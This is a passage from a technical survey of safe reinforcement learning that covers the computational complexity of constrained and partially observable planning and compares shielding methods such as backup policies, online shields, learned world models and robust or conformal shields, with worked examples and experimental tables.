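For 100 steps and ten binary digits, the bound is about 205,000 for one budget and 42 billion for two. Planning takes polynomial time if the number of budgets is fixed and the number of digits grows no faster than the logarithm of the model's size. They note that real computers use a fixed number of digits, so their method technically always runs in polynomial time, but they concede that it can still require a prohibitive amount of computation.

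The other approach is to let the agent exceed the budget slightly. If ε is the permitted excess, the planner rounds each cost down to a multiple of ε/H. After H steps the rounded total is too low by at most ε, so a policy whose rounded costs stay within the budget exceeds it by at most ε in real costs. The best such policy collects at least as much reward as the best policy that never exceeds the budget. For a fixed number of budgets, finding it takes polynomial time, provided that no single cost is too large compared with the budget or the size of the model. Some such condition is necessary, because with very large positive and negative costs the problem remains NP-hard even if the agent may exceed the budget slightly.

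In the example with two accounts, raising the limits from 6 to 7 removes the trap, and the agent can split the 3s. A designer who can't accept any excess can plan with a lower limit, so that the lower limit plus the tolerance equals the real limit. But planning with limits of 5 and a tolerance of 1 would find no policy in this example, even though one exists for limits of 6, because the charges add up to 12 and the two lower limits allow only 10.

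McMahan and Zhu tested the rounding method on random knapsack problems. Their exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. With a permitted excess of 10%, the rounding method solved 100-step problems in about two seconds. The version that plans with a lower budget earned nearly as much in every trial, so strict safety reduced earnings only slightly on these problems. But random knapsack problems are often much easier than the worst case.

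If there is only one budget, rounding rewards instead of costs lets the agent stay strictly within it. The method in McMahan's 2024 paper does this, and in polynomial time it finds a policy whose reward is as close as desired to the best possible.

### Average costs without randomness

Linear programming finds the best policy in polynomial time if the budget only has to hold on average and the policy may choose actions at random. In the example with two accounts, the agent can toss a fair coin to decide which account receives each charge. Each account then receives 6 on average, which meets its limit. But only two of the 32 equally likely outcomes keep both accounts within 6, so the agent breaks a limit with probability 15/16.

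Designers may not want a policy that randomises its actions. McMahan gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. If the policy must be *deterministic*, meaning that it never randomises, the problem is NP-hard even with a single average budget.

The knapsack shows why allowing randomness makes the problem easier. A randomised policy can take an item with probability 0.4, which adds 0.4 of its weight to the average, as if the agent had cut the item and packed only part of it. Packing is then easy, because the agent can take the items with the most value per unit of weight first and cut the last one to fit. A deterministic policy has to take whole items, which is the original NP-hard problem.

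The first proof, for discounted costs, is in Feinberg's *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000). It starts from the *Hamiltonian cycle problem*, which asks whether a traveller can visit every city in a network exactly once and return home.

A small calculation shows how a cost limit can express this question. Suppose the agent makes one journey between cities per step and a deterministic policy chooses each journey by the current city alone. Each visit home, including the start, earns 1 and costs 1, and each further step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. If the agent returns home every m steps, its total reward and total cost are both

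$$\frac{1}{1-0.9^m}.$$

With four cities, this is 5.26 for a loop of two cities, 3.69 for three, 2.91 for all four, and 1 if the agent never returns home. If the cost limit is set at the four-city value, a deterministic policy can earn 2.91 within that limit only if a tour of all four cities exists. A randomised policy may not need the tour. For example, if the network has a three-city loop through home and another route that never returns, the agent can choose the loop with probability 0.71 and the other route otherwise, which gives the same average.

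McMahan's rounding method also finds nearly optimal deterministic policies in polynomial time when there is one average budget. He notes that whether this was possible had been an open question for nearly 25 years. With two average budgets, finding any deterministic policy that meets both is NP-hard.

### A probability limit on a total

In a known environment, a planner can use linear programming to limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. A limit on the probability that a *total* exceeds its budget is much harder to meet:

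$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t > B\Big] \le \delta.$$

According to McMahan's *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), finding any policy that satisfies even one such limit is NP-hard, whether or not the policy may randomise. The result goes back to a 2011 paper by Huan Xu and Shie Mannor, who also gave an algorithm that is fast when the costs are small whole numbers.

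A single limit is enough to make the problem hard because it can set two budgets at once, one for spending and one for risk. Suppose an agent has to travel five stretches of road. On each, it can pay a toll or take a free road where it might crash. The tolls are 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, and the crash risks on the free roads are 3%, 3%, 2%, 2% and 2%, in the same order. A crash costs 100. The probability that the total cost exceeds 6 must be at most 6%.

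If the agent pays the two tolls of 3, its risk of crashing on the other stretches is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. If it pays the three tolls of 2, the risk is 1 − 0.97², also 5.9%. Every other deterministic choice either costs more than 6 in tolls or has a crash risk of at least 6.8%. This problem has the same structure as the puzzle of the two accounts, with money in one and risk in the other.

### Meeting every limit approximately

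McMahan's 2025 paper gives the first polynomial-time approximation for probability limits on totals, and the method also handles average, final and anytime budgets. In each state, the agent holds an artificial budget b for the rest of the run. For an average cost, it may take an action if it can divide b among the possible next states so that

$$c_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b_{s'} \le b.$$

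Finding the best division is itself a knapsack problem. The algorithm therefore goes through the next states one at a time and rounds the running sum at each. It also rounds the budgets.

The resulting policy gets at least as much reward as the best policy that meets the limits exactly, and it exceeds each limit by at most ε. For a probability limit, the tolerance applies to both the total and the probability, so the chance that the total exceeds B + ε is at most δ + ε. One problem can combine different kinds of limit, such as an anytime limit on a car's fuel and an average limit on its emissions.

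The running time is polynomial if the costs are not too large and the number of limits is fixed, but the bound still grows quickly. For one limit, it grows with the seventh power of the number of steps and the sixth power of the number of states, and for two limits, the powers are thirteen and ten. If the number of limits grows with the size of the model, keeping within ε of all of them is also NP-hard.

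Whether the tolerance is acceptable depends on the limit. A planner for a car with a 50-litre tank can set the limit at 49 litres and treat the last litre as the tolerance, and the car will still never run out of fuel. A tolerance in the *probability* is more serious, because it turns a risk limit of zero into a limit of ε.

### Finding a small set of states that a policy rarely leaves

Safety problems can also be hard when the policy is already chosen. Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies*, look for the smallest set of states that a run of the policy leaves with probability at most ρ. They call such a set a *SafeZone*. A manufacturer could test a robot arm thoroughly in those states and alert an operator whenever the arm leaves them.

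If ρ is zero, the answer is the set of all states the policy has any chance of reaching, which a graph search finds quickly. For larger ρ, the problem is NP-complete, even if all the probabilities are known and each run lasts only two steps.

The proof starts from a network in which every point has d links, and the policy follows a random link at each step. It is NP-hard to decide whether such a network contains a *clique* of k points, meaning k points that are all linked to one another. From any point of a clique, k − 1 of the d links stay inside it, so a two-step run stays inside with probability

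$$\left(\frac{k-1}{d}\right)^2.$$

If any link between the k points is missing, the probability is lower. A planner that could find the best set from every starting point could therefore detect cliques.

Choosing the most visited states can fail badly, because a run counts as safe only if all its states are in the chosen set. On a grid of 30 by 30 cells, a method that chose the most likely states at each step picked 60 cells that didn't connect, and no run stayed inside them. Cohen and colleagues' algorithm chooses whole runs instead. It needs only sampled runs, and it guarantees a set at most slightly more than twice as large as the best one and a probability of leaving it at most slightly more than twice the permitted level. On the grid, 250 of the 900 cells contained more than 80% of runs.

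### Hidden states

So far the agent has always known which state it is in. In a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, the agent receives an observation that may fit several states. In the earlier climbing example, a gust pushes the climber onto a left or a right ledge, where the only safe move is back towards the middle. In fog, the climber can't tell which ledge it is, and no move is safe on both.

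To guarantee safety absolutely, a planner can track the set of states the agent might be in, as it did with possible worlds, and run the backward algorithm on these sets. But n states have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) reports that deciding whether absolute safety is possible is EXP-complete. When the agent can see the current state, the same problem is P-complete.

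They also show that a safe policy can need an exponential amount of memory. In their example, the agent lands at random on one of several loops, whose lengths are the prime numbers 2, 3, 5 and so on. The agent can't see which loop it is on. After each ordinary move, it has an even chance of returning to a visible starting point.

Each loop has one ordinary action, which is deadly in that loop's last state. So after j steps, the action for the loop of length 5 is safe if j isn't a multiple of 5. When j is a multiple of all the lengths, every ordinary action might be deadly. The agent must then use a special action, which is deadly everywhere except in the last state of a loop.

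A safe agent therefore has to count up to the product of all the lengths. With ten loops, the environment has only 131 states, but the product is about 6.5 billion. The agent has an even chance of leaving a loop at every step, so it will almost never stay that long, but an absolute guarantee has to cover that case. Over unlimited time, an agent with too little memory will make the fatal mistake with probability 1.

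The problem gets harder if some risk is acceptable. Deciding whether a policy can stay safe forever with at least a required probability is *undecidable*, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger cite earlier work for this result. According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, the related problem of reaching a goal is undecidable even if the agent receives no observations.

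*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches a target with a probability above a fixed threshold. The proof translates a simple computer into a POMDP whose states all look the same. If the computer eventually halts, the agent can get above the threshold by repeating the right sequence of actions often enough. If the computer runs forever, no policy can. An algorithm for this planning problem would therefore also decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

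A planner can calculate the best probability of staying safe for one step, two steps, three steps and so on. If no policy can meet the required safety probability forever, the calculated value will drop below it at some finite horizon. If a policy can meet it, the value never drops below it, but the planner can't rule out a drop at a longer horizon. No formula can give a sufficient horizon for every POMDP, because the planner could use it to decide this undecidable problem.

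Better observations can help. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) studies environments where, roughly speaking, the agent keeps learning its exact state from time to time. In these environments, a planner can approximate the best probability in exponential time.

### Complexity by model and promise

The table below covers the main combinations of model and safety requirement. The environment is known and the agent can observe its state unless otherwise noted in the first column. The hardness results are for the worst case.

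| Model | Promise or task | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Never enter an unsafe state | Time proportional to the number of transitions; P-complete | *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms*; Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger |
| Explicit | Enter an unsafe state with probability at most δ | Polynomial time | Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger |
| Explicit | Keep the average cost within a budget, randomised policy | Polynomial time | McMahan (2024) |
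| Explicit | Keep the average cost within a budget, best deterministic policy | NP-hard | Feinberg |
| Explicit | Never exceed one budget, best reward | NP-complete | McMahan and Zhu |
| Explicit | Never exceed two or more budgets, any policy | NP-hard | McMahan and Zhu |
| Explicit | Exceed a budget with probability at most δ, any policy | NP-hard | Xu and Mannor, as cited by McMahan (2025) |
| Explicit | Exceed a fixed number of limits by at most ε | Polynomial time if costs are not too large | McMahan (2025) |
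| Explicit, fixed policy | Find the smallest set that runs rarely leave | NP-complete | Cohen and colleagues |
| Explicit, agent sees the outcomes of its next ℓ actions | Earn the best average reward | Polynomial time for ℓ = 1, NP-hard for ℓ = 2 or more | Pla and colleagues |
| Compact, no randomness | Never enter an unsafe state | PSPACE-hard | Bylander's theorem with a deadline added |
| Compact, opponent or random outcomes | Never enter an unsafe state | EXP-complete | Brenguier and colleagues; Rintanen |
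| Compact, random outcomes | Reach a goal with a required probability | EXP-complete | Littman |
| Black-box simulator | Find a safe sequence of H actions | Up to nᴴ simulator calls for n actions | The vault example |
| Uncertain, short description of many worlds | Have any chance of returning home | NP-hard | Moldovan and Abbeel |
| Uncertain, explicit list of worlds | Reach a target with probability 1 in every world | PSPACE-complete; polynomial time for a fixed number of worlds | van der Vegt and colleagues; Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) |
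| Uncertain, two worlds | Reach a required probability below 1 in both, within a tolerance | NP-hard | Raskin and Sankur |
| Explicit, hidden states | Never enter an unsafe state | EXP-complete | Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger |
| Explicit, hidden states | Stay safe forever with a required probability | Undecidable | Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger |

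## How do practical methods avoid the full search, and what do they still guarantee?

The hardness results apply to planners that must find every safe action, or the best safe policy, even in the worst case. An agent in operation can often work with only some of the safe actions, only those in its current state, or only a limit on its risk. Practical methods use this in four main ways, each of which replaces the full search with an assumption.

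| Method | What replaces the full search | What it can still guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a backup policy | One policy that is certain to stay safe | Absolute safety |
| Check states as they come up | A model of the surroundings and a short horizon | Low risk over the next few steps |
| Estimate the far future | Past experience | Nothing certain, though violations often drop sharply |
| Learn a model with error bounds | Data, and bounds that hold with a stated confidence | Limited risk, if the bounds hold |

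### One known way out

To show that an action is safe, a planner needs only one policy that can safely take over afterwards. It can therefore keep a backup policy ready, as Hans and colleagues did for their turbine, and check only that policy. An action passes if the backup policy would keep the agent safe from every state the action might lead to. If the agent's proposed action fails this check, the backup policy acts instead.

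This rule gives an absolute guarantee of safety if the agent starts in a state from which the backup policy is certain to stay safe. An action that passes the check leads to another such state. A step of the backup policy does too, because the rest of a safe run is also safe. The agent can therefore always follow the backup policy and stay safe, however it chooses its actions under this rule.

The check needs few simulator calls because the backup policy fixes every action after the first. With a deterministic simulator and n actions, the planner simulates H steps for each action, which takes nH calls. For ten steps in an Atari game with 18 actions, that is 180 calls, while a full search covers up to 3.6 trillion sequences. Each run has to continue until the backup policy reaches a state where the agent can stay safe forever, such as when a car is parked. For the gas turbine, the backup policy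 could be to keep cutting the fuel. Nine cuts are enough, so each run takes ten steps and checking all three actions takes 30.

However, the planner also rejects safe actions from which the backup policy can't recover. In the lava grid, "always move up" works from every dry cell, since the agent ends up bumping into the top wall, so the check with that backup policy allows exactly the safe moves. "Always move left" works from the top row too, but from the dry cell above the goal it leads onto the ice. An agent with that backup policy could walk to the top right corner but could never step down towards the goal. Because the planner checks only the backup policy, it never has to decide whether some other policy would have worked, which can take exponential time.

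The same check works with a risk limit. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains two policies at once, one to earn reward and a backup policy to make harm as unlikely as possible. Before each step t, a shield calculates the probability of harm if the agent takes its proposed action and then follows the backup policy from then on. If this probability is below an allowance εₜ, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

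The allowances may add up to no more than the total risk ε that the designer accepts. In a run with no fixed end, they can shrink over time:

$$\varepsilon_t = \frac{6\,\varepsilon}{\pi^2 (t+1)^2}.$$

These add up to exactly ε. The satellite shields had no such total, since they accepted a fresh 5% risk at every step.

Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the probability of harm over the whole run is at most ε if the backup policy's own risk from the start is below ε. However, their proof leaves out the risk that the backup policy takes before the shield first approves one of the agent's actions. Suppose ε is 5%, with an allowance of 2.5% for each of two steps. The shield rejects the agent's first action, and the backup policy's replacement has a 4.9% risk. On the second step, the shield approves the agent's action, which has a 2.4% risk. The total risk is 1 − 0.951 × 0.976, or about 7.2%.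 In general, the correct limit is the backup policy's initial risk plus all the allowances, which can come to almost 2ε. The stated limit of ε is correct if the backup policy starts with no risk.

The method also needs a finite horizon. Much like Thomas and colleagues, Goodall and Belardinelli assume that there is a number H\* such that if an action's risk ever reaches its allowance, it does so within H\* steps. If H\* is unknown, they suggest trying larger values until the agent is safe enough, but the designer may then learn from violations that the earlier values were too small.

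When the designer knows all the transition probabilities, the shield works from the first step of training. Goodall and Belardinelli compared this version with ProbShield, an earlier method that also uses the known probabilities but has the agent divide its remaining risk among the possible next states.

| Task | Required safety | Reward, RECREG | Safe runs, RECREG | Reward, ProbShield | Safe runs, ProbShield |
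|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | −21.4 | 95.1% | −26.0 | 99.0% |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 1.00 | 100% | 0.93 | 97.8% |
| Colour bomb | 99% | 26.3 | 99.7% | 19.0 | 98.5% |
| Mini Pacman | 99% | 0.995 | 99.7% | 0.966 | 99.3% |

RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield on every task. Each method fell short of the required level once, by no more than the margin of error. ProbShield can in principle permit more policies, but its agent has to learn how to divide the risk as well as how to act. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute its lower reward to that extra difficulty.

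### Checking states only as they come up

A shield for a whole environment has to cover many states that the agent will never visit. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that computes only what the agent needs next. The method suits agents that make decisions occasionally, such as a robot that can turn only at the ends of corridors. The shield computes which corridors the robot can safely enter next while it travels along the current one.

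The shield builds a small MDP from the current positions of the robot and of everything else that moves. This model contains only the states that they can reach by the next decision and in the h steps after it. For each corridor, the shield then computes the lowest achievable probability of harm within that horizon. A corridor passes if

$$\delta \cdot \text{risk of this corridor} \;\le\; \text{risk of the safest corridor}.$$

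With δ = 0.5, the robot may take any corridor with up to twice the lowest risk. If any corridor carries no risk, the shield allows only corridors without risk. It always allows the safest corridor, so the robot always has at least one option. If another robot chooses its route in the meantime, the shield can repeat the calculation with fewer possibilities.

The researchers tested the method on a two-player version of Snake, in which each player steers a growing snake and tries to eat apples without colliding. They timed 200 calculations for each horizon. Up to a horizon of 17 steps, every calculation took less than a second. At 20 steps the average was still under a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. Near 30 steps the average exceeded ten seconds, and the slowest took minutes.

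The computing time therefore still grows exponentially with the horizon, but it hardly depends on the size of the whole game. Lengthening the snakes from 10 to 15 cells made little difference, although the number of possible positions grows exponentially with a snake's length. For comparison, Könighofer and colleagues cite a similar setting in which computing a shield in advance for every state took about six hours, with a horizon of only ten steps.

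The remaining guarantee covers only the next h steps and depends on the shield having the right probabilities for how the other player behaves. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may still enter a state where every option is dangerous. They recommend a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring decision points, but that may not be enough in a corridor that is one cell too long. They also can't guarantee that a calculation will finish in time, so the method is only suitable where the agent can safely do something else in the meantime, such as wait.

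In Snake, a shield with a horizon of 15 was enough to keep a simple learning agent from ever losing to a collision during training. The agent then won 96 of 100 games with the shield still in place, while an agent trained without a shield won 54.

The shield has to stay in place after training because an agent that trains behind it has little reason to learn about collisions. Könighofer and colleagues trained neural-network agents in four ways, then had each play 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. A strict shield blocked actions with a risk above 1%, and a lenient one blocked those above 50%. Two of the agents received a penalty of −100 for each blocked action.

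| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

Without a shield, the agent that had experienced collisions in training did best. With the shield, all four agents did about equally well and lost only when the other snake finished its apples first.

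### Estimating the far future from experience

A backup check or an online shield needs a model to simulate future steps. In *approximate model-based shielding*, which Goodall and Belardinelli introduced in 2023, the agent learns this model from experience. The model is a neural network, called a world model, that predicts what will happen and whether the agent will break a safety rule. Before each action, the shield samples several hundred simulated runs. If too many of them contain a violation, the backup policy acts. Another network can estimate the danger after the simulated runs end.

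RECREG has a version of this kind, in which the imagined runs follow the backup policy after the first action. Goodall and Belardinelli tested both methods on the submarine game Seaquest with two rules. The first allowed the submarine to surface only with a diver on board and forbade it from running out of oxygen or getting hit. The second required it to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The violation rates are in units of 10⁻⁴.

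| Method | Reward, first rule | Violation rate, first rule | Reward, second rule | Violation rate, second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model without a shield | 2,440 | 5.30 | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| World model with a penalty for violations | 706 | 9.83 | 580 | 1.86 |
| Approximate model-based shielding | 2,350 | 4.20 | 2,480 | 2.00 |
| RECREG with a world model | 3,140 | 4.43 | 2,700 | 2.52 |

The shields made little difference under the first rule, which good players mostly follow anyway. The shields cut violations of the second rule by more than 85% without lowering the reward. Some violations remained, whereas the shield that Alshiekh and colleagues built from a hand-made model had prevented every violation of similar rules in this game.

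Sampling error alone rules out a strict guarantee here. The shields drew 512 imagined runs per decision and accepted a risk of 1%. The formula in the RECREG paper requires about 26,500 runs to estimate a probability to within one percentage point with 99% confidence. With 512 runs, the same formula gives an accuracy of only about seven percentage points, even if the world model is perfect. The 1% allowance also applied again at every step, and a game could last 27,000 steps. Goodall and Belardinelli say that choosing the allowance freely gives up the formal guarantee.

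Ju and colleagues' method for walking robots trains a network on recorded runs, so it doesn't need imagined ones. Each moment in these runs is labeled by whether the robot fell within the next H time steps. Five copies of the network make separate predictions, and the shield relies on the more pessimistic ones. It then makes the smallest change to the robot's action that should keep the predicted safety from dropping too fast.

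On flat ground, this predictor warned of a fall 30 time steps ahead on average, compared with 12 for an earlier predictor called SafeFall. On uneven ground, the averages were 25 and 17. In the last five steps before a fall, it still classified 8% of unsafe episodes as safe on flat ground and 18% on uneven ground, compared with 17% and 25% for SafeFall. The shield enforces its condition less strictly when the five copies disagree. This keeps an uncertain prediction from causing abrupt movements, but it weakens the shield in unfamiliar situations, where the robot may need it most.

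A different way to look further ahead is to judge whole manoeuvres. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, use *options*, which are ready-made routines such as driving to the next junction on the left. A network learns the probability that an option o will be safe from beginning to end:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s, o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)\big(\beta(s') + (1-\beta(s'))\,P(\text{safe} \mid s', o)\big)\Big].$$

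Here a is the option's next action, s′ is the state that follows, and β(s′) is the probability that the option ends there. The one-step probability P(safe | s, a) comes from the same kind of logic program that Yang and colleagues used for Pacman. If an option has ten steps and each is 99% safe, the whole option is safe with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The designer has to supply the options, and each must end within a fixed number of steps. Under that condition, Ascari and colleagues prove that the equation has exactly one solution and that repeated calculation finds it.

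One test used a city map where, 30% of the time, the agent repeated its previous move instead of making the one it had chosen. An agent that brakes just before it reaches a pedestrian may therefore fail to stop. Compared with a one-step shield, the option shield reduced violations by 75% when its network was trained during the task, and by 98% when the network was trained beforehand. On a larger map, where the safe route was a long detour, agents with the one-step shield had few violations but never learned to reach the goal. Agents with the option shield reached the goal, and had almost no violations when the network was trained beforehand.

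This shield multiplies the probability of choosing each option by its estimated safety and rescales the results to add up to 1, so the agent can still choose dangerous options. If the agent would choose a manoeuvre that is 10% safe 99% of the time and a completely safe one 1% of the time, it still picks the dangerous one 91% of the time after the adjustment. The equation also measures safety only until the option ends. An option can therefore score 100% and still leave the agent at a junction where every further option is dangerous, just as a one-step check lets the agent walk onto the ice.

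Better networks would reduce violations further, but no estimate learned from examples alone can support an absolute guarantee. A rare danger may never appear in the data, as when the planner tried a move on the ice 1,000 times without encountering the danger, and a network trained on such data can't distinguish that move from a harmless one. The network also has to extrapolate to states missing from its data.

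Learning from reward can also lead the agent to encounter the network's mistakes more often than it would by chance. If the shield wrongly approves a dangerous action that earns a high reward, the agent will tend to keep choosing it. Goodall and Belardinelli note that researchers have seen agents get stuck proposing such actions in robotics environments. They record a value of zero for every action the shield rejects, so that the agent learns to prefer others, but this works only once the shield has recognised the danger.

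### Staying safe for every model that fits the data

A planner can work out how wrong its estimate might be and plan for the worst case. Suppose the data on the lava grid show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of slipping on an icy cell is between 0.05% and 0.2%. In the worst case, the crossing ends in lava with probability 1 − 0.998³, or about 0.6%. A planner with a risk limit of 1% can allow the crossing, but one with a limit of 0.5% has to forbid it, even though the true slip chance is 0.1% and the true risk is only about 0.3%.

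Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build a shield on this principle in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They use data from earlier runs or a simulator to compute a set of possible transition probabilities for each state and action. These sets contain the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence. They then design the shield for the least safe probabilities in the sets.

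The agent begins with a risk budget equal to the designer's limit. Whenever it acts, it has to divide what is left among the possible next states. If y is the current budget and v(s′) is the share for state s′, the shield requires

$$\max_{P} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, v(s') \le y,$$

where the maximum is over all probabilities P in the set. Each v(s′) must also be at least as large as an upper bound on the risk the agent would face from s′ if it then acted as safely as possible. The budget therefore never promises more safety than the agent can deliver.

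In the example of the two rooms with deadly doors, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. It can assign a budget of 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, or the reverse. It can also assign 0.5 to each and then take the deadly door half the time. Because the agent commits to these budgets before it knows which room it will enter, the shield doesn't need to infer what the agent would have done in the other room.

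Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield allows all the policies that are safe for every model in the set, and no others. Heck and colleagues had shown that shields which only permit or forbid actions can't always do this when the risk limit is between 0 and 1. In experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, shields built this way kept the agent within the limit and let it earn more reward as the number of samples grew. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact sometimes let the agent exceed the limit.

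The guarantee depends on the collected data being representative, which holds with, say, 95% confidence. If the data are representative, the probability of a violation is at most the chosen limit. If that limit is zero, the shield has to forbid any cell where the set still includes some chance of slipping, and samples alone can't rule out that chance.

Looking further ahead makes the data requirements steeper, because small errors in a model accumulate. Suppose the learned probabilities for each step differ from the true ones by at most α in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. We can then imagine the model and the real environment running side by side and parting ways with probability at most α at each step. Over H steps, they part with probability at most

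$$1-(1-\alpha)^H \le \alpha H.$$

With an error of 0.1% per step, the estimated risk can be wrong by about 1% after ten steps and nearly 10% after a hundred.

To keep the total error below ε′, the model therefore needs an accuracy of ε′/H at every step. The RECREG paper's formula for the number of times n that the agent must try every action in every state is

$$n \ge \frac{2H^2}{\varepsilon'^2}\,\ln\frac{|S|\,|A|\,(2^{|S|}-2)}{\delta},$$

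where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and δ is the accepted chance that the estimate fails. For an environment the size of the lava grid, with 15 states and four actions, a horizon of 10, an error of 0.01 and δ = 0.05 give about 35 million tries per action and state. Doubling the horizon multiplies this by four. If the designer knows that each move has only two possible outcomes, about 16 million are enough. These are worst-case figures, but they show what the guarantee costs when it rests on data alone.

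Goodall and Belardinelli measured the effect in their Pacman task, where the requirement was 99% safe runs.

| What the shield has | Reward | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| The true transition probabilities | 0.995 | 99.7% |
| A model estimated from experience | 0.063 | 98.4% |
| No model, only learned risk estimates | 0.912 | 89.4% |

With the true probabilities, the agent was safe and earned nearly all the reward. With an estimated model, it stayed close to the required safety level but earned almost nothing. Without a model, it kept most of the reward but broke the rules in about one run in ten. Across all nine tasks in the main comparison, the versions with an estimated model and with no model each fell below the required safety level in four, mostly in the larger environments.

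When a model predicts states instead of probabilities, errors can multiply as well as add up. At a fuel level of 0.90, the turbine's humming grows by a factor of 1.8 per step, so a measurement error of 0.01 becomes a prediction error of about 0.1 after four steps and 3.6 after ten. A longer lookahead needs margins so wide that hardly any action passes the safety check.

No formula gives the maximum size of a neural network's prediction errors, but *conformal prediction* bounds them by measurement. For example, the designer has the network predict 99 recorded runs it wasn't trained on and notes the largest error in each. The 95th smallest of these errors becomes the bound. If a new run comes from the same source as the others, its largest error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so it stays within the bound with probability at least 95%.

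*Conformal reachability* uses this bound to check actions. The planner predicts where an action and the steps after it will take the agent, then surrounds each predicted state with a region whose margin is the size of the bound. The action passes if none of these regions contains an unsafe state. Scarbro and colleagues apply conformal prediction to perception as well. Their shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state the agent might be in, according to the prediction.

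A single bound based on the largest error from each run covers all the steps at once. Separate bounds for ten steps would each have to hold with probability 99.5% to give 95% overall, which takes at least 199 recorded runs. The method works with any network, but it requires the new run to resemble the recorded ones. An agent that is still learning changes its behaviour and so visits states that the recorded runs didn't cover. The designer then has to collect new runs or widen the margins.

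### Learning from nothing

All these methods start with a backup policy, a model, a simulator or earlier data. Without any such knowledge, an agent can't guarantee zero violations while it learns, because it doesn't know whether an action is safe before taking it (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020, *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*).

An agent that doesn't know its environment can't guarantee zero risk, even if a safe action always exists. Suppose the agent has n actions and could be in any of n worlds, where in world i, action i causes harm at once and every other action is safe forever. The agent makes its first choice before it has seen anything, so it picks action i with the same probability pᵢ in every world. Its risk in world i is therefore at least pᵢ. These probabilities add up to 1, so the risk is at least 1/n in at least one world. An agent that knew which world it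 was in could avoid the harmful action and face no risk.

As in the vault, a faster computer wouldn't help, because the agent lacks information. The agent also can't avoid the risk by doing nothing unless it knows that inaction is safe, and inaction isn't safe for a helicopter in the air.

If the agent knows one safe action, it can repeat that action forever, but this may teach it nothing about the others. Whenever it tries an action it doesn't know to be safe, the attempt causes harm in some possible world. To explore without any violations, the agent therefore needs knowledge that lets it judge actions before it tries them. In SafeMDP, this knowledge came from the assumption that safety values change smoothly from one place to the next. The Mars rover had it because it could see a cliff from a distance.

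This limit applies to the learning versions of RECREG. Their guarantees require the agent to try every action in every state many times, and the convergence proof requires infinitely many tries. Some of those actions are ones the shield should block, but blocking them keeps the agent from collecting the data the theorem requires, and allowing them lets the harm happen. Only the version with the true transition probabilities guarantees safety from the start of training.

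Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the conflict by assuming that the data already exist. If the data come from a simulator, violations there harm nobody, but the guarantee depends on how well the simulator matches the real environment. If they come from real runs, someone had to explore before the shield was ready, and the guarantee doesn't cover any harm that occurred then.
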